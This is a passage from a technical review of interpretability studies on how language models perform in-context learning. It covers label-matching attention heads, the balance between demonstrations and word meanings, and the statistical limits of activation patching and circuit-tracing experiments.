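The lookup hardly works when each label appears only once. With one example per class, the model gave the right label about 20% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60–80% with two examples per class and 96% with six. With four examples that all had different labels, Qwen answered with one of those labels on only 10% of prompts.

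Gao and Gao attribute this to the fact that attention weights add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when it has nothing to read. In these models, the reader heads then attend to the first position in the prompt, known as an attention sink. One strong reader in Qwen puts 91% of its attention there when no label repeats.

Sixteen heads in the first few layers detect labels that have occurred before. Later heads collect this signal at the final arrow, where it makes the readers attend less to the first position. Adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels lowered the score of the first position, relative to the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three strong readers. Random directions of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats. Removing the sixteen heads eliminated about half of the signal, and the source of the rest is unknown.

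This signal comes from the outputs alone, since a model can detect that "quil" has appeared twice without using any of the sentences. The labels therefore supply the possible answers, and their repetition indicates that the prompt contains a useful mapping from sentences to labels.

Gao and Gao trained small transformers, with 3.4 million parameters, from scratch on artificial sentences, and their results suggest why a model would develop such a check for repetition. When the examples always predicted the query's label, the models learned the lookup but not the check. In another version, the answer was unpredictable in prompts with no repeated label, so copying from the examples never helped there. The models learned this task in four of five training runs, and all four developed the check. Their margins were about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they did not.

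The simple learner used earlier to explain Liu's nonsense labels behaves much the same way. If four examples have four different labels, a larger α always makes the prompt more likely, so the learner predicts another new label. If two labels appear twice each, the α that makes the prompt most likely is about 0.88, and the learner gives an 82% probability that the next label will be one of those two.

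The check for repetition varies between models. Llama still answered with one of the labels on 67% of prompts where no label repeated. In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing the attention heads that detect repetition had the expected effect on the internal signal but not on the answers, so the full chain from repetition to answer holds only in Qwen.

### Labels with meanings of their own

Arbitrary labels isolate what the model learns from the prompt. With labels such as "animal" and "food", the model can also rely on what the words mean. To measure both influences, Gao and Gao gave the models each prompt twice, once with the ordinary labels and once with the two words exchanged. In the exchanged version, the demonstrations and the meanings of the words favour opposite answers. If N is the margin with ordinary labels and F the margin with exchanged ones, where the answer that follows the demonstrations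 counts as correct, then:

```
part that follows the demonstrations   R = (N + F) / 2
part that follows the word meanings    P = (N − F) / 2
```

In all three models the parts are similar in size, with R between 2.7 and 2.9 nats and P between 2.2 and 2.7. They nearly cancel when the labels are exchanged, so the model has almost no preference between the two answers. In the Qwen3 family, both parts grow with model size, but R grows faster:

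| Parameters | N | F | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Wei and colleagues took the growing ability to follow reversed labels as a sign of emergence. Here it appears as a gradual shift between two influences that are both present in the smallest model. Larger models also have more heads that suppress the label's usual meaning. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, R is 7.30 and P is 6.75, so tuning made both about 2.5 times as large and left their balance almost unchanged.

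The split also suggests why random labels do so little harm on familiar tasks. With random labels, the part that follows the demonstrations should average out to about zero. The part that follows word meanings would remain, and its margin of 2.2 to 2.7 nats would make the correct label 9 to 15 times as likely as the other. Accuracy would stay high while confidence fell, which is the pattern Kossen and colleagues measured. Gao and Gao did not test random labels, so this is only a prediction from their numbers.

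This separation also depends on P and R being independent. If the model relied more on demonstrations when they agree with what the words mean, half of that extra reliance would count towards P, even though it comes from the demonstrations. R already depends on the labels, since Qwen's margin on the same sentences is only about 1.6 nats when the labels are arbitrary. Gao and Gao found that more heads take part in the lookup when the label is an ordinary word, including dozens that hardly matter for arbitrary labels.

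### Features that never become keys

The lookup can sort sentences only by features that the model already represents. However many examples they were given, the models did not learn to sort words by parity or by their third letter, or to apply rules about digits. None of these features was linearly readable at the arrow. When Gao and Gao manually wrote the class into the label positions and the query of a parity prompt, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the mechanism worked at least partly once it had a class to match.

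The evidence on which features can serve as keys is correlational, but it fits Zheng and colleagues' results on the string-length task. LLaMA-7B could learn that task, and the key feature was visible in the model's early layers.

A prediction about longer prompts failed. Gao and Gao describe the attention that a reader pays to the matching labels with a formula that follows from the way attention weights work:

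```
attention to matching labels  =  m·e^L / ( m·e^L + (N − m) + c )
```

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt, and m is how many of them follow a sentence of the query's class. L is the head's preference for a matching label over a non-matching one, and c covers everything else, including the first position. When L and c were fitted separately for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations, the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It was also fairly accurate on prompts with one label per class.

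With eighteen demonstrations, the typical error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, about twice the limit the researchers had set in advance. Nearly all heads attended to the matching labels less than predicted. One Qwen reader gave them 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine, whereas the formula allows up to about 25%. Each head seems to divide a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are, and the researchers don't know why.

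The account covers two-class tasks with short sentences, single-token labels and at most twelve demonstrations, in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Why Gemma-2 showed no matching

Bakalova and colleagues found no sign that Gemma-2 matches the query to similar examples, since keys or attention queries taken from another prompt for the same task worked about as well. Much of the difference is due to the tasks.

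In the capitals task, the answer comes from pretraining and any example helps to identify the task, so it matters little which output positions a head attends to. In sentence classification with arbitrary labels, the answer can come only from the prompt, and half of the label positions hold the wrong label for the query. A head that attended to them all equally would pick up information about which two labels exist but not about which one is correct.

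The same patch should therefore have a different effect on sentence classification. In the capitals task, keys from another prompt still point to countries and their capitals. But in a prompt about food and animals, keys from a prompt with the classes in a different order would direct the readers to the wrong labels. The models and prompt layouts also differ, so running both tasks on Gemma-2 would give the clearest comparison.

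Cho and colleagues had proposed that models match the query to examples with similar text. Gao and Gao's results support matching by class, since replacing one food sentence with another made almost no difference. This doesn't rule out the copying that Lyu and colleagues saw with near-duplicates of the query, because an ordinary sentence of the same class is rarely that similar to the query.

### Separating the task from its pairs

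Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, tried to separate recognising a task from retrieving one of its pairs within the same kind of prompt. The schema is the type of task, such as matching names with sports, and a binding is a particular pair, such as Tim with basketball. The study used nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters.

To transfer a schema, Kim took the output of a late MLP from a prompt that matches names with foods and inserted it into one that matches names with sports. The model's probabilities shifted towards food words in every trial. To transfer a binding, Kim used a source prompt that paired Tim with basketball and a target prompt that paired him with tennis. Kim replaced the target's whole residual stream with the source's after layer 22 of a 24-layer model, OPT-1.3B. The model then answered "basketball" 62% of the time.

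Kim concludes that the schema and the binding are separate mechanisms. However, their success rates are not comparable, because any shift towards food words counts as a transfer of the schema, while a binding counts only if it produces one exact word. The patches also overlap, since the residual stream at layer 22 already contains the output of the late MLPs below it.

Both patches act at the query position near the end of the model. Tao and colleagues found that the last position can already hold the chosen label word by then, so the binding patch may have moved only that word. The patches also don't show whether the information came from the example inputs, the outputs or their pairing.

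The explanation for the failed bindings is uncertain too. Kim attributes most of them to the model copying another recent example, but there were only 11 failures, 8 of which fit this explanation. The paper also contradicts itself about prior knowledge. It reports a success rate of 83% for answers the model already considers likely and 42% for unlikely ones, but reverses these figures elsewhere.

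### When the signal is the gap between two answers

Gao and Gao found no step in their models that resembles fitting a rule, and they describe in-context learning in their setting as retrieval. Retrieval cannot explain a task whose correct answer never appears in the examples. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied such a task, in which every sum is one too high:

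```
1+1=3
2+2=5
3+3=
```

The answer that follows the examples is 7. In their behavioural tests, Ye and colleagues excluded examples that contained the answer to the query, so the models could not copy it. All six models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples.

In the example "1+1=3", the useful information is the difference between the given answer and the one the model would otherwise have predicted. Neither the input nor the answer is informative on its own, because "1+1" looks the same in ordinary addition and "3" is the ordinary answer to "1+2".

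Ye and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 9B uses this information. At each equals sign in the examples, the model can already compute the ordinary sum. At the answer that follows, one group of heads attends back to the equals sign, and the researchers propose that these heads register the mismatch. At the final equals sign, another group attends to the answer positions of the examples and adds one to the result. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads in this second group with their outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

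Each of these heads does part of the computation, and only their combined output adds one to the input. With 3 as the input, for example, one head raises the score of 4, another lowers the score of 2, and a third lowers the score of 3 itself.

The evidence for the first group is weaker. Disabling these heads restored ordinary addition almost completely, which shows that they matter but not that they compute a gap. In the first example, the state at the equals sign is the same whichever answer follows, because the answer comes later. The heads therefore copy the same information from that state, and the answer can change their output only by changing how strongly they attend to the state. When the researchers added the heads' outputs to a prompt in which each number equals itself, the model leaned towards the next number up, as expected, but also towards the next number down.

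The heads that add one also take part in other tasks that shift an answer, such as replacing each letter with a later one in the alphabet or choosing option B when A is correct. They help less when the shift depends on the sum. In base 8, 13 plus 35 is 50, so a model that starts from the ordinary sum of 48 has to change both digits. Gemma-2 changed both in only 16 of 100 such cases and usually gave the ordinary sum instead.

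## How much confidence the interventions justify

The evidence for output positions in Cheng and Zhang's patching experiment comes from 50 runs per condition on one pair of tasks. With so few runs, chance alone can shift a percentage by several points.

### What 50 runs can show

Cheng and Zhang report Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For k transfers in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

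```
[ p + z²/2n  ±  z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ]  /  ( 1 + z²/n )
```

| Positions patched | Transfers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| all example positions | 48 of 50 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| outputs | 47 of 50 | 94% | 84% to 98% |
| inputs | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

The gap between outputs and inputs is far too large to be chance, whatever its explanation. The gap between 96% and 94% is harder to interpret. Cheng and Zhang infer from the overlapping intervals that the inputs provide minimal information, but judging how large a contribution is consistent with the data requires an interval for the difference. If the runs are independent, Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives −8 to +13 points, so patching the inputs as well could lower the transfer rate by as much as 8 points or raise it by as much as 13.

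A paired test such as McNemar's fits better if both conditions used the same 50 prompts. It counts only the runs in which one patch succeeded and the other failed, and checks whether the split between them is consistent with a fair coin. The totals above allow three splits in favour of the full patch: 1 to 0, 2 to 1, or 3 to 2. Each is as even as possible for an odd number of runs, so none of them is evidence of a difference.

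This test could not have detected a contribution from the inputs, whatever the full patch did. The output patch failed in only three runs, so the full patch could do better in at most three. Three coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time, and it takes six to bring that below 5%. A layer or task pair where the output patch works about half the time would leave room to detect a contribution, and measuring the margin would avoid the ceiling.

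The other results in the paper rest on even fewer runs. With ten runs, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. The 90% rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B has an interval of 60% to 98%, and the 40% rate for Gemma-2-2B has an interval of 17% to 69%, so the true difference between the two models could be as small as 8 points or as large as 75.

### What the interval covers

An interval only covers variation in whatever the experiment sampled repeatedly. All 50 runs in the main test share one model, one layer and one pair of tasks, so their interval predicts what would happen with more prompts of the same kind, but not with another pair of tasks. Cheng and Zhang's rates range from 0% to 100% across task pairs. A claim about tasks in general needs many tasks, and 56 pairs built from eight tasks are not independent samples because many of them share a task.

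Measurements that share a prompt or a set of examples also tend to resemble one another. If n measurements come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation within a group, they are worth about this many independent ones:

```
effective n  =  n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )
```

With 400 measurements in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is about 60.

Liu dealt with this problem in the study of repeated labels, where eight examples labelled "cat" made models answer "cat" to descriptions of dogs. To find the layers responsible in Pythia-1B, Liu ran each query again after balanced, correctly labelled examples. Liu then inserted the attention outputs from the last position of that run, in layers 7, 10 and 11, into the run with repeated labels. The measure was recovery:

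```
recovery  =  (P patched − P repeated labels) / (P balanced labels − P repeated labels)
```

Here P is the probability of "dog". It was 0.048 with repeated labels, 0.443 with balanced labels and 0.431 after the patch. Average recovery was 98.4%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 112%. (The average probabilities give 97%, so the reported figure is probably an average of the recoveries for individual queries.)

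The experiment produced 400 measurements from different queries and random seeds. To calculate the interval, Liu drew whole seeds at random with replacement, kept all the measurements from each seed drawn, and averaged the recovery. Liu repeated this 5,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. This method accounts for the grouping of measurements by seed, although Liu warns that intervals from only 10 to 20 seeds may be slightly too narrow.

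A seed changes only the order of the same eight examples, so the interval covers variation from order, which has a large effect in this task, but not variation from the choice of examples, the task or the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best three layers recovered only 42%.

### Averaged and single source prompts

In the main test, the inserted activations came from a prompt with the same query. Liu also repeated the patch with activations averaged over the prompts for the other queries. Recovery rose to 108.1%, a statistically clear increase of 9.7 points.

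An average keeps what the prompts have in common and blurs the rest. All these queries described dogs, so the common part may include the answer "dog". Even the patch from a single prompt may carry that answer, since it is applied at the last position and in layers where the model may already have computed it. If so, the high recovery shows that these layers can deliver the answer from the balanced prompt, but not that they cause the failure.

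Cheng and Zhang inserted averages over ten source prompts. The bias in their experiment could be larger or smaller than Liu's, or in the opposite direction. Running the same patch with single source prompts would show how much the averaging matters.

### Choosing layers and heads

Researchers usually choose layers and heads by testing many and keeping the best, so the top score is partly luck. Even if 560 candidates were equally good, the highest measured score would be about three standard deviations above their true score.

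Liu tested all 560 possible sets of three from Pythia-1B's 16 layers. The chosen set ranked second with a recovery of 113.5%, while the average was 18.0% and only 1.4% of the sets exceeded 80%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the choice of layers, but it could still have inflated the score. To check, Liu divided 20 seeds into four groups, and recovery averaged 102.9%. Three of the groups shared no seeds with the search and scored 95.3%, 95.3% and 104.1%, an average of 98.2%. The fourth shared some seeds with it and scored 116.8%. Selection would produce a higher score on shared seeds, though four groups are too few to be sure that it did so here.

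Gao and Gao chose heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. For comparison, they also removed random sets of the same size from the same layers, because removing almost any two dozen heads changes a model's output somewhat. On the new prompts, removing the 24 heads that counteract the most recent label raised Qwen's margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. Some sets gave less clear results. Removing 20 reader heads from Llama lowered the margin by 0.56 nats with twelve demonstrations, but with six the effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.32 to +0.21.

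The new prompts came from the same pools of sentences as the old ones, so they test whether the heads matter for new combinations of those sentences. This is an easier test than one that uses new material.

### What replaces the activation

To remove information from a position, a researcher has to put something else there, and the result can depend on what replaces it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation and that the effect of noise depends strongly on its strength. With slightly less noise than one well-known study used, a model can still recover the correct answer. They generally prefer activations from a second prompt, which also tend to be closer to what the later layers normally receive.

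Gao and Gao saw how much this matters when they tested whether the heads they had named were enough to produce the answer. They kept the outputs of those heads at the final arrow and replaced the outputs of all other heads at that position. The table gives Qwen's margin, in nats, for arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The intact model's margin was 0.55.

| Source of the replacement | Named heads kept | Random heads kept | No heads kept |
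|---|---|---|---|
| average over ordinary text | −0.88 | −0.79 | −0.81 |
| another prompt with the same two labels | 0.27 | −0.10 | −0.14 |

With averages from ordinary text, the named heads look useless, but so does every other set. Those averages are far from the heads' usual outputs on these prompts, and replacing about a thousand heads with them leaves the later layers with a state unlike any they normally handle. With replacements from a matched prompt, the named heads keep about half the margin and random heads keep none of it. (The named set had 67 heads in the first test and 79 in the second, but the random sets show that the replacement made most of the difference.)

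The researchers' first matched control contained an error. The data file stored each prompt several times in a row with different label pairs, and they took the replacement from the next prompt in the file. For the arbitrary labels, that was the same set of sentences with another pair of invented words, so the replaced heads still received information about the right class. The named heads did better than the whole model by 0.49 nats with this control, but worse by 0.28 nats with a properly matched prompt. The difference of 0.77 nats is larger than the margin the test was meant to explain.

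The same mistake had the opposite effect on prompts with ordinary labels, because the next prompt had the two labels exchanged and the replacement therefore supplied evidence for the wrong answer. Gao and Gao found that one conclusion about SmolLM3 reversed after the correction. Collecting more prompts can't fix an error like this, since every prompt in the file has the same kind of neighbour.

A score above 100% also doesn't show that an explanation is complete. When Gao and Gao later kept 189 heads, the margin rose 0.89 nats above the intact model's, because many of the discarded heads work against the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how a researcher can seem to recover all of a model's performance by finding half of the heads that help and leaving out all the ones that hurt.

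The margin can also mislead by rising when a patch only damages the model. Before a patch, the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. Damage makes the model's predictions more even, which lowers that probability and raises the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two answers separately.

### A patch that works in any transformer

Some patches succeed whatever the model has learned. For example, Gao and Gao patched the keys and values at the label positions in every layer and reproduced the whole effect of exchanging the labels, but they prove that this patch must reproduce it.

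Take two prompts of the same length that differ only at certain positions. While the model processes the target prompt, replace the keys and values at those positions, in every layer, with the ones from the source prompt. The proof then goes layer by layer:

1. Before the first layer, every other position has the same token in both prompts, so its state is the same.
2. Suppose these states are still the same when they enter some layer. Attention at one of these positions uses its own query, which is the same, and keys and values from all earlier positions. Those from unchanged positions are the same, and the patch has replaced the rest with the source's. The output of attention is therefore the same as in the source run.
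3. The MLP works on each position separately, so the states are still the same when they leave the layer. The argument then repeats for the next layer.

The final position is among the unchanged ones, so the model gives exactly the source prompt's answer. The proof doesn't rely on training. After pointing out the problem to Gao and Gao, a reviewer confirmed the result on transformers with random weights.

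Patching every layer at the positions where two prompts differ can't show whether inputs or outputs matter more to the model. If the prompts differ only in their labels, an all-layer patch at the label positions transfers 100% of the effect. If they differ only in their example sentences, an all-layer patch at the sentence positions does the same. Both results follow from which words the researcher changed. A patch gives information about the model when it covers only some layers, only keys or only values, or positions whose words are the same in both prompts.

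### Backup components

More data also can't turn evidence that a component is sufficient into evidence that it is necessary, because models often have several components that can do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do a task. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so a researcher who removed the main heads would measure only about 30% of their normal contribution.

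In Pythia-1B, Liu found four heads that together recovered 87.6% of the gap between repeated and balanced labels. However, zeroing the heads that push hardest towards the repeated label did not restore the right answer. Liu attributes this to redundant pathways. But accuracy with balanced labels also fell, so zeroing the heads may instead have damaged the model's ability to answer with any label.

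A search that removes heads one at a time can miss whole groups of redundant heads. In layers 22 and 23 of Qwen, removing all the heads that Gao and Gao had not yet named lowered the margin by 0.36 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. When the same heads were removed individually, the reductions added up to only 0.01 nats. Testing the positions of five examples one at a time could miss their combined effect in the same way, because all five demonstrate the same task.

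Whether effects seem to add up also depends on the scale. Liu reports recovery in terms of probability and describes the heads' joint effect as greater than the sum of its parts. The last column of this table converts the figures to log-odds, using the average probabilities from the main experiment:

| Heads patched | Recovery in probability | Recovery in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 34% |
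| 2 | 39.1% | 59% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 93% |
| 8 | 129.8% | 117% |

The second head adds more probability than the first, and the next two add more still, but in log-odds each further head adds less than the ones before it. Probabilities change slowly near zero and faster towards the middle, so similar increases in log-odds can produce growing increases in probability. The conversion to log-odds is approximate because it starts from averages, but it removes most of the reason to think that these heads amplify one another.

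### Interactions that single patches miss

Some interactions are invisible to any experiment that patches one place at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which ones. Suppose that component A feeds into component B, and describe the output of each by one number, a and b. In the simplest case the connection is a straight line, so that patching A moves B to b = ma + c. Patching B leaves A at its normal value, a₀. Every single patch therefore has either b = ma + c or a = a₀, and this product is zero in all of them:

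```
g  =  (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)
```

Adding any multiple of g to an explanation of the model's output doesn't change the explanation's predictions for single patches. Two explanations can therefore give the same predictions for every single-patch experiment but different predictions for changing A and B together.

To count how much remains undetermined, Kadu and colleagues consider all explanations that are polynomials of up to the third degree. With two components, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single patches fix only 7 independent combinations of them. That leaves 30.0% of the dimensions undetermined. With five components there are 56 coefficients and 16 fixed combinations, which leaves 71.4%. In general, for k components and degree d:

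```
undetermined share  =  1 − (1 + kd) / C(k + d, d)
```

The result is relevant to the pairing of inputs and outputs. If a model compares the state at an example's input (A) with the state at its output (B), then A and B interact. Patching only the inputs and then only the outputs may not reveal that interaction.

Real connections are nonlinear, which leaves fewer interaction terms hidden from single patches. For idealised connections that include normalisation, the hidden terms start at the fifth degree, and for those with a softmax or a gate there are none. Kadu and colleagues also analysed 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In none of them was a third-degree term completely hidden from single patches, but the evidence from single patches was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible when both places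 were patched at once. Visibility is the average squared size of the term over the states that an experiment reaches. It measures how easily the experiment could detect the interaction, which may itself be absent. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data.

The interaction can be measured with four runs, where Y is the model's preference for the correct answer:

```
T  =  Y(A and B patched) − Y(A patched, B held fixed) − Y(B patched) + Y(neither patched)
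```

If T is zero, B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Kadu and colleagues measured T in GPT-2 small on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over a drink, the model names Mary as the recipient. B was a head that copies the name, and A was a head that steers B away from the repeated name. In the median run, changing A altered B's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, though the largest change within a run had a median of 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, below both limits the researchers had set beforehand.

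This is reassuring for one pair of head types on a task without demonstrations. The comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too close to numerical noise. The experiment also fixed the copying head's output, so it didn't test whether the other head changes what gets copied.

Cheng and Zhang already have the four conditions for such a test of inputs and outputs: neither patched, inputs patched, outputs patched, and both patched. Transfer rates are a poor scale for it, however. Suppose the margin in favour of the source task starts at −6 nats, patching the inputs adds 3, and patching the outputs adds 9. The model then switches tasks only when the outputs are patched:

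| Patched | Margin | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −6 | 0% |
| inputs | −3 | 0% |
| outputs | +3 | 100% |
| both | +6 | 100% |

The transfer rates make the inputs look irrelevant, although in this invented example they supply a quarter of the total change.

The patches also have to be comparable in strength. When Kadu and colleagues' single patches went further beyond the normal range of activations than their joint patches, 105 of the 185 runs seemed to contain something that joint patches constrained less well. After the researchers matched the ranges, only 9 did. Input and output patches often differ in strength in a similar way, because an example sentence has many more tokens than its label.

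### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Circuit tracing adds another source of uncertainty, since repeating a search can produce a different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the circuits differ. In the main task, the model had to continue a repeated series of words, so that after "A B C D ... A B C" it should answer "D". The words came from frequency bands ranging from rare to very common. An automatic method found each circuit by deleting connections as long as the output barely changed. This produced 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

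The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. For repeated searches within the same frequency band, the overlap ranged from 0.795 in the smallest model to 0.385 in the largest. For searches in different bands, it was 0.013 to 0.032 lower. Someone who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words would therefore find large differences, but two circuits for common words would differ almost as much.

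The circuits also worked in much the same way. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one band to those found for every band, accuracy on the other bands improved 81% to 97% as much as on the original band. Separately, they trained small models to follow two different rules and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same method found this difference, so it can detect specialisation in at least some cases.

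Finding different heads for two kinds of prompt is therefore weak evidence for two mechanisms. A difference in what the heads do is better evidence. The extra heads that Gao and Gao found for ordinary-word labels provide this better evidence, since they have little effect on the answer when the labels are arbitrary.

The way researchers score a circuit can hide these problems. They can keep only the connections in the circuit or, more leniently, every outgoing connection of each component in it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the lenient option raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Gao and Gao's tests that keep whole heads are lenient in this sense, so they are better evidence for the choice of heads than for the exact links between them.

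Even a perfect search might find more than one valid explanation of a network's behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe two 2025 studies by Méloux and colleagues. One, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined all the possible explanations of very small networks trained on logical functions. It found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed the same causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. The other study found that scores from a faster, gradient-based way of ranking connections vary a lot between inputs. More inputs would make those scores more stable but would not reduce the number of valid explanations.

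### What to report

A study that compares the inputs and outputs of examples should report:

- the words that differ between the source and target prompts, with one comparison that changes only the inputs and one that changes only the outputs
- the margin with neither, either and both sides patched, along with the probability of each answer and paired intervals for the differences
- the number of example sets, prompts, task pairs and models, and which of these the intervals cover
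- the exact source of the inserted or replacement activations, and the result with at least one other choice
- how the researchers chose the layers and heads, and how these performed on new material against many random sets of the same size
- the effect of removing components in groups as well as one at a time
- the overlap between circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of prompt
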